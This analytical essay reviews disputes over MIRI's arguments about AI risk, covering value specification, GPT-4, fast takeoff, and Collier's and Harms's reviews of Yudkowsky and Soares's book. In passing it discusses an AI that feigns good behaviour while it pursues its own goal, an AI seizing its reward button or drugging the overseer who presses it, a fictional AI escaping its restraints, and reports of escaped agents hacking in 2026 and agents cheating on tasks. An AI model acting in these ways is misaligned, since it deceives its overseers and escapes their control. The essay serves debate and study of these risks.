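Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He called prediction straightforward and said the hard part was shaping an AI's preferences. He said the complexity of values matters because a very detailed goal is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one. He compared progress on prediction to progress on ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need ball bearings but isn't held back by a lack of them.

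Soares argued in 2017 that preferences are harder to get right than beliefs. An AI has an incentive to correct false beliefs, which tend to make it worse at achieving its goals, but no such incentive to change a wrong goal, because it judges its performance by that goal. One critic replied that trainers choose what to penalise, so if half the training examples reward an AI for acting well, training will correct bad behaviour just as it corrects false beliefs. Defenders answered that an AI with an unrelated goal could work out what its trainers wanted and do it for as long as that served its own purposes, leaving no bad behaviour for training to correct.

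Barnett thought that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him from the start, since he had never said that MIRI expected superintelligences to misunderstand people. He guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" representing many earlier and worse critics. That seems right about the opening of Yudkowsky's reply, but the point about ball bearings also applies to Barnett's actual argument.

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one at a time. He pointed out that the AI in the fable about smiles can hold a conversation in English. He also put Soares's remark about extracting preferences back into context. Soares was discussing how to find the part of an AI's model of the world that represents what a person wants, connect it to the AI's goals, and keep it connected as the model changes. The paper that remark comes from gives a simpler example, an AI that is supposed to produce diamonds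 and recognises them by their carbon atoms. If it adopts a new physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms in its model, which would leave it with almost nothing to aim for.

Bensinger is right about this quotation. Giving sensible answers to moral questions does not solve the problem Soares was describing there, so the quotation offers little support for Barnett's case. The paper's abstract also says that a machine smart enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

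Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become good at language so early. He took the confusion as evidence that the story of the cauldron "might not be very useful" unless its tellers make clear that the AI understands English. He later wrote that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment.

### Asking a model what is good

Another commenter summarized the dispute as a two-line exchange between straw versions of Yudkowsky and Barnett. The straw Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex, so an AI is very unlikely to end up caring about them by chance. The straw Barnett replies that a short piece of code can now point to roughly the right values by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Barnett called this "a reasonably accurate summary", especially of his own part.

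To illustrate the straw Barnett's point with invented numbers, suppose that writing out human values takes 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no choices. Someone who made every choice by flipping a coin would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of getting them all right. If an instruction to consult GPT takes only 20 bits, the chance of producing it by coin flips is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A programmer can also type the instruction without relying on chance.

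Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction. He argued that people have always been able to ask each other what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. He wanted anyone who saw GPT-4 as a reason for much more optimism to describe a specific way of using it.

Critics thought the phone call was a bad analogy. The person who answers is slower and less intelligent than the superintelligence, and knows almost nothing about the situation. A language model built into an AI could be as capable as the rest of the system and share all its information. These are real advantages, but the critics assumed the AI would act on the model's verdicts, and Bensinger's side thinks nobody knows how to ensure that.

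A commenter who declined to discuss who had said what raised a different objection. He argued that training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data, so the right goal has to become simpler relative to its rivals. Suppose that the right goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and a bad one takes 990, and that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. The bad goal is then 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. If a better model of the world cuts the two descriptions to 20 bits and 10 bits, the bad goal is still about 1,000 times as likely. On this argument, GPT-4's grasp of human values is good news only if it shortens the description of the right goal more than those of the wrong ones.

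### The note on the 2007 essay

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to find human values very hard to understand or predict. He said that the essay's example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that its point was the complexity of human values, which mattered in a larger argument about what people would need to get an AI to want.

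A later reviewer of Barnett's post complained that the note implausibly denies that the essay is a parable about AI. He thought that he and many others, including people at MIRI, had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023 about how hard it would be to get human values into a convenient form, and that the people at MIRI were being defensive about it. He also thought the denials made the young Yudkowsky look like a bad writer with bad readers.

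The complaint is partly fair. The pump is not literally an AI, but people, including Yudkowsky, have long used it to explain AI. Bensinger, defending him, mentions a 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky gave the same example and said the problem was the agent's "utility function". *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction for general readers, retold the story and called an Outcome Pump a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a "super-butler". An animated version, Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), came out eight days before Barnett's post, and a catalogue entry describes it as a lesson in how hard it is to specify our values to a powerful optimiser.

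The rest of the note is better supported, since the 2011 paper backs Yudkowsky's statement that the example concerned what an agent wants rather than what it can predict. The note is also a good example of how to annotate an old text, because he dated and signed it and left the essay below it for readers to check.

Barnett restated his criticism under the essay and described the essay's subject as outer alignment. Yudkowsky called this anachronistic because the term was coined after the essay. Barnett said he was using the term only as a label for something plainly in the text. His use of it passes Pocock's test, because the owner of the pump is trying to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. The label would mislead only if it suggested that in 2007 Yudkowsky was distinguishing this problem from the problem of getting an AI to adopt the function.

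### Understanding

The crudest form of the charge, that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, is false. Bensinger's 2013 title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", contradicts it, as do the 2016 fable and the 2017 footnote, all of which predate GPT-4. Yudkowsky regretted that nobody had foreseen GPT-4 and that MIRI therefore had no disclaimer ready, but Bensinger's title comes very close to one. Yudkowsky's reply about superintelligence is a clarification. People who remember hearing that AI would lack common sense did not make it up, though, since the 2012 introduction said that a mind that had not evolved alongside ours "wouldn't know what not to do".

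A commenter called gallabytes made a better version of the charge. Gallabytes wrote that everyone agrees Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand whatever people understand. The dispute is about earlier systems. According to gallabytes, Yudkowsky very clearly thought a major part of the problem was that AIs would not understand human concepts and preferences until they were superintelligent, or very slightly before then.

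Barnett offered Yudkowsky's 2010 comment "Well said" as some support for this claim. Yudkowsky was praising a remark about controlling the Earth and understanding an English sentence, which came from an argument about speed. Its writer noted that computers had needed only a few decades to get from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters, and doubted that the step from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long. One reader concluded that the prediction could still come true. The remark does not address alignment, so it is weak evidence for gallabytes's claim.

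Bensinger's 2013 essay is stronger evidence. It argued that programmers couldn't just tell an AI to be friendly, partly because the initial "seed" AI might not understand them. That reason no longer holds, since GPT-4 has a fair idea of what "be friendly" means despite being far from superintelligent. But Bensinger gave other reasons, mainly that an AI's goals don't follow from what it knows. The idea that AI might understand human values only late in its development was therefore part of MIRI's case, though the texts don't support calling it a major part.

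Bensinger proposed imagining someone telling Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master language years before superintelligence. He was fairly sure that Yudkowsky would not have felt that this solved a major part of the problem. Nobody can check that, but Bensinger also asked for a concrete benefit, which was reasonable, and gallabytes supplied one. Developers can make an AI reason in written English, which people can read. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He thought that the success of deep learning was a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how such systems work, but that language models were a small reason for optimism, because readable sentences might become an essential part of an AI's thinking.

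MIRI expected events to happen in a different order, and Bensinger has said publicly that this expectation was wrong. This is a revision, and the remaining disagreement is about how much it should matter.

### Specifying

After Barnett explained that he meant a usable function and not mere understanding, Bensinger thanked him for the clarification but did not think that MIRI had "ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem".

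That is hard to reconcile with what people at MIRI wrote. Barnett quotes a page from Arbital, the website Yudkowsky helped create, about a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. The page says that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem" of value identification, and that as of 2017 every formal proposal of a related kind had quickly failed. Yudkowsky also treats specification as the difficulty in his question about the strawberry. The idea circulated more widely too. *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, the abstract of a 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, lists how to "formally specify goals that are in fact beneficial" as one challenge and how to create an agent that reliably pursues its goals as another.

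It is less clear that GPT-4 came close to supplying the function MIRI wanted. Barnett says that this function should reflect ordinary people's judgements fairly accurately and that a machine should be able to optimise it safely. A function can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Suppose a model rates a million plans and gets all but 100 right, but those 100 are disasters and it gives them the highest scores. Someone who picks a plan at random has a one in 10,000 chance of picking a disaster, while a machine that searches for the highest score will pick one every time.

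Yudkowsky had made this point before GPT-4 existed. In the 2016 talk he called it "edge instantiation" and illustrated it with the molecular smiley faces from his 2006 chapter. Barnett acknowledges that MIRI's side discussed the problem extensively. He is optimistic because checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and people can use other AI tools to help. He may be right, but GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions are not much evidence either way.

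Both sides can quote the same old texts partly because the early writers pictured an AI that pursues whatever goal a programmer types in. For such an AI, specifying the goal and getting the AI to pursue it are nearly the same job. They are separate jobs when the AI is trained, because developers can have a good description of what they want and still not know what goal the trained system has. When Yudkowsky says that MIRI was always talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, he is including work that Barnett counts separately. Soares did separate the two jobs in 2017, when he said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the result correctly to the part of the AI that chooses actions.

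Barnett is right about the history. MIRI did think human values would be hard to specify, and by 2023 a machine could do part of that work much better than anyone would have expected from MIRI's old texts. Bensinger's denial looks like a retreat, though probably an honest one, because under his version no progress on the function could have counted against MIRI. The retreat is small, since nobody has produced a function that is safe for a very powerful machine to maximise. A fair restatement from MIRI would be that judging ordinary outcomes proved easier than its writers had suggested, but that they still expect the judgements to fail under heavy optimisation.

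### Caring

MIRI writers discussed the problem of getting an AI to care about human values years before GPT-4 appeared. Bensinger wrote about it in 2013. Yudkowsky's 2016 talk abstract, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, described the task as "pointing" an agent at the intended values or at a simple task. In 2017 Soares said that the most important part of alignment was being able to look inside a system and confirm that its internal targets matched the intended ones. The later claim that caring is hard therefore clarifies MIRI's earlier position.

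In Barnett's caricature, MIRI's people say that pointing an AI at any chosen goal is about 99 per cent of the difficulty. Soares has called it "the lion's share" and says that this has long been his view. None of the four old texts gives it so large a share. In the stories of the pump and the broom it is not a difficulty, because both machines pursue exactly the goal they were given. The emphasis has shifted, and Bensinger has partly admitted this by saying that MIRI should have said more about inner alignment.

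GPT-4's good behaviour does not refute the claim about caring, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for good behaviour from weak systems. In the fable from his 2016 talk, the AI behaves well while it is weak, and he warned that a badly designed system is "going to appear to work for now". But this makes the claim difficult to test before AI is powerful enough for it to matter. One critic asked what anyone knows about a model's inner workings that would show it only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them.

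On a closely related question, a commenter who agrees with MIRI thought that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem was making powerful AIs care robustly, even under much greater pressure to get results. He named a clearer test of his view than most people on either side did. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could build a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters to catch bad requests and answers.

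Later models have shown that AI can understand what people want. The programming agents of 2025 worked from instructions in ordinary English, which they could not have done if they took requests as literally as the broom did. Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation for the hacking by OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026, since an AI that can plan a break-in can also explain why its developers would object to one. The developers may have failed to specify what they wanted, by rewarding results without ruling out such methods. Or they may have ruled those methods out in training, and the agents used them anyway because they didn't care about the rule.

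Barnett predicted in 2023 that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. The prediction has held up well for assistants that answer requests in a chat window. The agents' hacking might count against it if they were going to extreme lengths to finish a modest assignment, though Barnett did not say how many years "near-future" covers.

Neither side has changed its position much. In the exchange under the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky granted that a perfect evaluator of outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but said they would still be too hard because nobody can direct an AI toward a chosen goal. Barnett answered that making an AI care about one simple thing, the evaluator's verdict, must be easier than making it care about all human values. Yudkowsky replied that the evaluator has to exist somewhere in the physical world, and that if it is a person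 pressing a button, the AI may learn that it can drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, and he was still arguing against MIRI's view in an essay he co-wrote in 2025.

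## Whether the argument needed a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky replied to Clara Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Everyone agrees that he expected one, but there is a dispute over whether his case for danger depends on one. To settle it, a judge has to examine the structure of his argument rather than the meaning of an old sentence.

### Testing whether a premise is load-bearing

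Whether an argument needs a premise depends on which conclusion is at issue. We can test this by replacing the premise with the most likely alternative and seeing which conclusions still follow, and how strongly. Suppose a neighbour argues that a family is in danger because their house has faulty wiring and no smoke alarm. If the house turns out to have an alarm, a fire is still possible, but the neighbour can no longer conclude that the family would sleep through it.

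The neighbour might answer that the alarm's battery is probably flat. That may be true, but it is a new premise that replaces the old one, and the neighbour has to give some evidence for it. Critics can also err by assuming that an argument depends on everything its author believed.

"Fast takeoff" is a hard premise to test because people use the phrase for several things, including AI improving itself, rapid progress, and a sharp break between the AIs that people can study and the first AI that could overpower people. These can occur separately. For example, an AI might improve itself slowly, or a company might make a sudden jump because its engineers found a better training method.

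### What Yudkowsky expected

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local jump in some AI's ability. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and he expected the AI to end up far smarter than anything else around. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, which did not happen at any single moment.

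Yudkowsky gave his main reason in a post from that December, *Hard Takeoff*. People have used their brains to improve technology, but they haven't been able to use that technology to redesign their brains. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would use each improvement to help make further ones, much as an investor reinvests the interest on a bond. Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either stall or explode. It would rise at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a narrow possibility he called a "keyhole".

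A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's equation for reinvested growth, d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*, has no "keyhole", his term for the narrow set of conditions a slow takeoff would require. The doubling time is about 0.69/*m*, so ability doubles about every week if *m* is 0.1 per day and about every seven years if *m* is 0.1 per year. The equation doesn't make either value more likely. Yudkowsky had already told another commenter that most possible speeds are much slower or much faster than human ones, so an AI that landed in between would be a coincidence. The second commenter replied that it wouldn't be, because people would do all the early work on AI and it would depend on the human economy for its parts. So far this reply has held up well.

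In Bostrom's later version, an AI's rate of improvement is the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. If the AI supplies that effort itself, its growth is exponential when the difficulty stays constant, but it improves by the same amount each year when the difficulty rises in proportion to its ability. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reader's guide to his book, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

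Even in 2008, Yudkowsky thought self-improvement was only one way an AI might suddenly become much more capable. He thought it might also take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or programmers might finally learn to use hardware that was already fast enough. He noted that human intelligence had been a break with the past even though humans never rewrote their own brains.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the case with an example from nuclear physics. In the chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came late, and with the same ratio and no delay it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood uranium well enough to pull out the control rod a few inches at a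 time and stop when he chose. Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands intelligence well enough to control a self-improving AI in the same way.

The 2013 paper is the best text for the load-bearing test because he also set out the whole argument in it. He listed four theses:

- An AI can improve itself on a timescale that seems fast to people (the intelligence explosion).
- A mind can have almost any goals.
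- Human values are too complex to reduce to a simple rule.
- Most goals give an AI reason to gather resources.

He argued that if the first thesis is true, people are unlikely to succeed for long by reacting to AIs, restraining them or punishing them, and the first AI to improve itself strongly may determine the future. He concluded from the four theses "in combination" that an enormous amount depends on whether people can build that AI with stable goals that match human values. He thought it possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", to design a friendly AI, and he did not conclude that people would fail to do so.

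His institute, MIRI, gave the thesis the same prominence, listing it first in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion". An explosion was plainly part of MIRI's argument at the time.

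### From village idiot to Einstein

The remark people quote most often in this dispute was, on its face, about how minds compare, not about speed. In *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008), Yudkowsky described a diagram from his lectures that put a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that ran far to the right. He wrote that the distance from the idiot to Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because both have the same parts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had told him that Einstein belonged well over to the right.

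A short distance between brain designs doesn't by itself imply that AI will cross it quickly. In 2025 at least one person defended Yudkowsky by saying that the essay was only about how much room there is above Einstein. Yudkowsky had just agreed publicly that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He declined the defence and confirmed that he meant he had been wrong about how long AI would take to cross it. This is an unusually clear revision, since he held himself to a stronger reading of the essay than his defender did.

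In his own defence, he estimated that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. He also said he had won a bet with people who expected slower progress. But five years is still much longer than weeks or hours. Someone who had worked at MIRI remembered understanding him to mean that AI would take days, weeks or months to go from being almost useless at intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity.

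Some defenders think the diagram may yet prove right. They argue that language models reached a roughly human level quickly because they learned from human writing, then slowed down because geniuses wrote much less of it. An AI that learned in some other way might pass Einstein's level without slowing down. This explanation may be true, but nobody seems to have offered it before the models slowed down, so it can't count in the old prediction's favor.

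### Who won the 2008 debate

Both sides have claimed to have won the debate. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had done better than Hanson. Gwern Branwen was amazed in 2022 that anyone could disagree, given that a few simple and very general designs were taking over one field of AI after another. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He had also expected AI to learn from Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, well before it could learn from ordinary writing.

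The most careful scoring is by a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, who went through the 700-page debate collection *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). For each prediction that events had tested, 1a3orn asked which debater's followers would have been more surprised. 1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and on whether AI would come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson, in 1a3orn's view, did better on whether AI projects would converge on similar designs and benefit from each other's improvements, and on whether computing power would matter more than clever algorithms. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996.

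1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall. That seems fair for 2023, and the points Hanson won matter more here than Cyc does. If improvements spread from one project to another, a single AI is less likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. But 1a3orn scored only the side predictions. Neither debater had been proved right about what happens once an AI can do AI research as well as people can.

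### Collier's review and the replies

Collier called fast takeoff a "key plank" of earlier versions of MIRI's case and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, giving it, by her count, two sentences in the introduction. They argue that humanity will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, and will fail because nobody solves such a hard problem on the first try. Collier thought this argument made sense only if today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them doesn't help. She expected people to get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is quite fast.

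Collier also complained that the conclusion had stayed the same even though the technology was completely different. In 2006, she wrote, Yudkowsky assumed that people would build AI by hand, and argued that its values would shift suddenly as it improved itself. In the book, he and Soares argue that AI will have alien values because developers train it and can't write its values in. She added that training might count against the conclusion, since the most capable models learn from human writing and have so far misbehaved for fairly understandable reasons. Chatbots that flatter users, for instance, keep them coming back.

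Max Harms of MIRI wrote in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the first four steps of the book's argument, from the possibility of superintelligence to the tendency of almost any AI to seek power, hold however fast AI improves. He said that Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately left it out of the AI takeover story in the middle of their book. The AI in that story improves itself very little until it has already won.

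Harms also separated having one try from having no practice. If astronomers spot an asteroid late and there is time to launch only one mission, engineers can use everything they know about spacecraft, but they get only one try, because a miss kills everyone. In the same way, people may learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they will still have no experience of an AI that can succeed.

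Harms was answering an earlier version of Collier's review, which made a stronger claim than the one now online. He quotes her as calling the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows", a phrase that no longer appears. The current version says that fast takeoff is central to the belief that extinction is nearly inevitable, which is a much narrower claim. It mentions that Yudkowsky was responding to an earlier version but doesn't list what changed, so someone who reads only the current text could think Harms was attacking something Collier never wrote.

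In the comments under Harms's post, Collier said she had chosen the most extreme wording and now agreed that it was inaccurate. She still believed that the book's case needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first really dangerous AI and the ones before it. In the takeover story, engineers leave a new AI to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape its restraints. Other commenters replied that several ordinary engineering advances had made that AI more capable, and that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but couldn't act on them. Collier answered that if the new AI is only a stronger version of the old ones, people should be able to learn something useful from the old ones' failures.

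Collier and Harms ended up closer than their essays suggest. Collier said the case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but that she couldn't see the argument that it was certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't show that extinction is certain. He also rejected the easy defense that the authors only meant we would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques. He wrote that what matters is whether the techniques will be good enough when somebody builds it.

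### The argument about designed systems and the argument about trained ones

A defender answered Collier's complaint about technology by dividing the argument into an older layer, about AI that people design, and a newer one, about AI that people train. A designed AI may change its goals as it learns to think better, or it may pick up a systematic bias because it searches imperfectly among possible hypotheses. Enough understanding and careful design could solve these problems. Developers can't directly choose the goals of a trained AI, so it will probably end up with some they didn't intend, and it may still change its goals later.

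On this account the second layer was added to the first, which would explain why Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer alone gives a 70 per cent chance of failure, independently of the other. A designed system, which faces only the first layer, fails 70 per cent of the time, while a trained system faces both and fails 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91 per cent of the time.

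The defender set out these two layers only after Collier's review, but both are older. The main part of the first is in the 2013 paper, where Yudkowsky named keeping a self-improving AI's goals stable as one of the design problems people would have to solve. Soares described the second in his 2017 talk, where he worried that a system could learn a goal that matched people's goal only in training. Yudkowsky complained that neural networks are opaque as early as 2006. So most of the defence was in print before the criticism, though the old texts don't present it as one argument with two parts.

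Those texts also show that Collier and Harms each got part of the history wrong. Harms did not remember the argument ever being that an AI's goals would shift during takeoff. But in 2013 MIRI said its main concern was that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with "known, stable preferences", so unstable goals were a large part of the argument. Collier's summary implies they were the whole argument, but Yudkowsky also thought it would be hard to give an AI the right values at the start.

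The defender also claimed that the problem of unstable goals doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because an AI could change its goals just by learning to think better, as people do. That is a good reply about goals, but it doesn't show why people couldn't react in time, which Yudkowsky used the intelligence explosion to explain in 2013.

### Two conclusions, two results

The first conclusion, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, does not depend on a fast takeoff. Even if AI improved steadily over twenty years, a mind could still have almost any goals, and most goals would still give it reason to gather resources. These were the first two premises that Yudkowsky put to Caplan in 2016. People might hand over more and more of the economy to systems whose goals they had got slightly wrong, and notice too late. The danger is smaller than in a fast takeoff because they would have more chances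 to notice. Collier herself accepts the conclusion, and said she would agree with a book arguing that there was an unacceptably high chance we might all die.

The second conclusion is that catastrophe is nearly certain and there is only one try. Suppose developers who face a superintelligence without practice have a 5 per cent chance of getting its goals right, so the chance of catastrophe is 95 per cent. Now suppose progress is slow enough for them to work on five weaker generations first, and each gives them a 20 per cent chance of finding a method that will also work on the superintelligence. The chance that they find no such method is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.33 × 0.95, or 31 per cent.

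But if each generation gives them only a 1 per cent chance, the result is 0.99⁵ × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Near certainty is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff only if practice on weaker systems teaches almost nothing that works on the last one. Yudkowsky seems to believe something like this. Harms imagines him answering that current research is insufficient rather than irrelevant, and that civilisation is too inadequate to solve such a hard problem even with ten years of smooth progress.

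This premise takes the place of the fast takeoff in the argument. It may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some, mostly cases in which AIs got round their developers' safeguards. Collier thinks such cases show that developers should be careful, but not that they must fail, since other safeguards have worked.

The claim that there is only one try is partly a matter of definition. If "superintelligence" means an AI that can take over the world, then nobody survives a mistake with one. Collier pointed out that this leaves open whether an AI much cleverer than people could take over. She thought that would depend on how people and other AIs responded, and on slow work such as laboratory experiments in biology. A mistake with an AI that was superhuman but not yet able to take over would leave people another try.

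Yudkowsky's answer therefore holds for the first conclusion, but it holds for the second only with the extra premise. This refutes Collier's original claim that everything in the book depends on an explosion, but not her narrower one.

Yudkowsky's answer is hard to classify as a restatement. In 2013 he derived his conclusion from four theses together, and he now says he can do without one of them, which changes the argument. He had given some notice of this by 2018, when he told Sam Harris that an AI might become dangerous without rewriting itself, though that remark covered self-improvement and not speed. Not everybody seems to have noticed, since Harms says that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. But it would be unfair to call the change a retreat, because Yudkowsky is reported as saying only that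 his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, not that they never did.

### Why critics say both that the argument changed and that it never did

Critics sometimes complain that MIRI has replaced its old argument with a new one, and sometimes that it has learned nothing since 2008. These complaints are compatible, because the first is about the argument's premises and the second is about its conclusion. Collier makes both. The blog Bayesian Investor nearly does too, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to adopt a broader picture of AI but still sound as if they are thinking in terms of the old one.

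When someone's reasons change and their conclusion doesn't, it is reasonable to suspect that they started from the conclusion. But they may also have had several good reasons all along, and losing one needn't change much. If so, the surviving reasons should appear in the earlier texts, and here they mostly do. The author's confidence should also have fallen when a reason failed, unless another became stronger at the same time.

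Yudkowsky's conclusion became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2025. In 2013 he thought a friendly AI was difficult but possible, and MIRI's strategy was to do the research and encourage others to do it. By 2025 he thought that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and he wanted governments to stop it. He attributes much of the change to the success of deep learning, which produced systems whose inner workings nobody can read. That is a real reason for more pessimism. But AI's slow progress from village idiot to Einstein was a reason for less pessimism, because it gave people years to study AIs of roughly human ability. He has said much less about how far that should have changed his view.

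### The pace of progress in 2026

AI progress in 2026 has been faster than Hanson's comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests, but slower than the takeoff over weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described. In March the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles that people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. One test can't measure general ability, but a rise that large in eight months fits Bostrom's moderate takeoff better than his fast or slow one.

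Scott Alexander once described a hard takeoff as an AI going in one month from being as smart as a cow to having proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun. Nobody has started building such a ring, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, more than three and a half years after GPT-4, which was already much more capable than a cow.

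The loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008 has partly closed. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. So far this has not produced a jump within weeks or put one system far ahead of the rest. A defender of the forecast can say that the real test hasn't begun, because people still direct the research. This is fair, since Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that he expected the full explosion only when AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. But the defense will become less persuasive as people do less of the research. If AI did nearly all of a company's research for several years and progress was still slow enough for people to follow, the 2008 forecast would have failed.

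Recent evidence is more favorable to Yudkowsky on algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do. That weakens one of the points 1a3orn gave to Hanson. But Kaplan still thought computing power might be the most important resource for AI research, and the companies making these discoveries have enormous amounts of it, unlike the small team in a basement.

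Some researchers who still expect an intelligence explosion now describe a slower one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. At that pace, developers would have several generations of AI to practise on, but perhaps only months to learn from each.

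## Claims that events have confirmed the old warnings

People can reread an old text to find a successful prediction in it, just as they can to excuse a failed one. Suppose somebody wrote in 2008 that advanced AI would do things its makers did not want. Since then chatbots have flattered their users, made up facts and praised Hitler, and an admirer can say the writer foresaw any of these. If none of them had happened, the admirer could have cited some other fault, because no software works exactly as its makers want. The same worry applies to Muehlhauser's 2026 exercise with Claude, which credited early writers with getting the general form of the problem mostly right.

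### What a fair match needs

A later event supports an old warning if the author named the behaviour, explained what would cause it, and would have been wrong if it had not occurred.

A specific prediction is less likely to come true by luck. Thousands of events fit "AI will misbehave", but far fewer fit "an AI rewarded for passing tests will tamper with the tests". The cause also matters, because the same behaviour can have several causes. If an author predicted that AIs would lie to protect their goals, a chatbot that bluffs because its raters preferred confident answers is little evidence about whether AIs protect their goals.

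People who say an event confirmed a warning most often forget to ask what its absence would have shown. If an event should raise confidence in a theory, its failure to happen should lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a warning and a rival theory are equally likely to be true. If the warning is true, there is a 90 per cent chance that AI agents will be cheating on tasks by 2026. If the rival is true, the chance is 80 per cent. When the agents do cheat, the reader's confidence in the warning rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. Had they all been honest, it would have fallen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33 per cent. A supporter can claim the 3-point gain only if they would have accepted the 17-point loss. Many would instead have said that the agents were biding their time, which would mean that the warning never really implied a 90 per cent chance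 of cheating.

The rival view's forecast matters just as much. If that view had implied only a 10 per cent chance of cheating, the same event would have raised the probability that the warning was correct from 50 to 90 per cent.

### The charge that the theory fits everything

Matthew Barnett, who had argued in 2023 that MIRI should update on GPT-4, later made a broader accusation with two colleagues. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "only ever explains data after the fact". The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and published the essay on its website. They open it by complaining that their critics say their work will destroy the world. Because they have an interest in Yudkowsky and Soares being wrong, readers have reason to check their quotations, but should still consider their argument.

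They ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that also predicts something about weaker systems. They argue that nobody can test a theory in time if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect language models, or how easy it would be to make AI at today's level behave in a friendly way, but later said their theories had always been compatible with both. They conclude that either the two reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were too vague to be proved wrong.

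A third possibility is that an old claim was clear and critics missed it. In 2013, Bensinger wrote that a superintelligence would know what people meant but not care. The charge of goalpost-moving is therefore too sweeping as a historical claim, though it fits other cases better, such as his later denial that specifying human values had been an important part of the problem.

Barnett and his colleagues have a stronger case when they object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour. In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's friendly talk is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and his colleagues reply that one could say this of anybody. A coworker who brings in cookies could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

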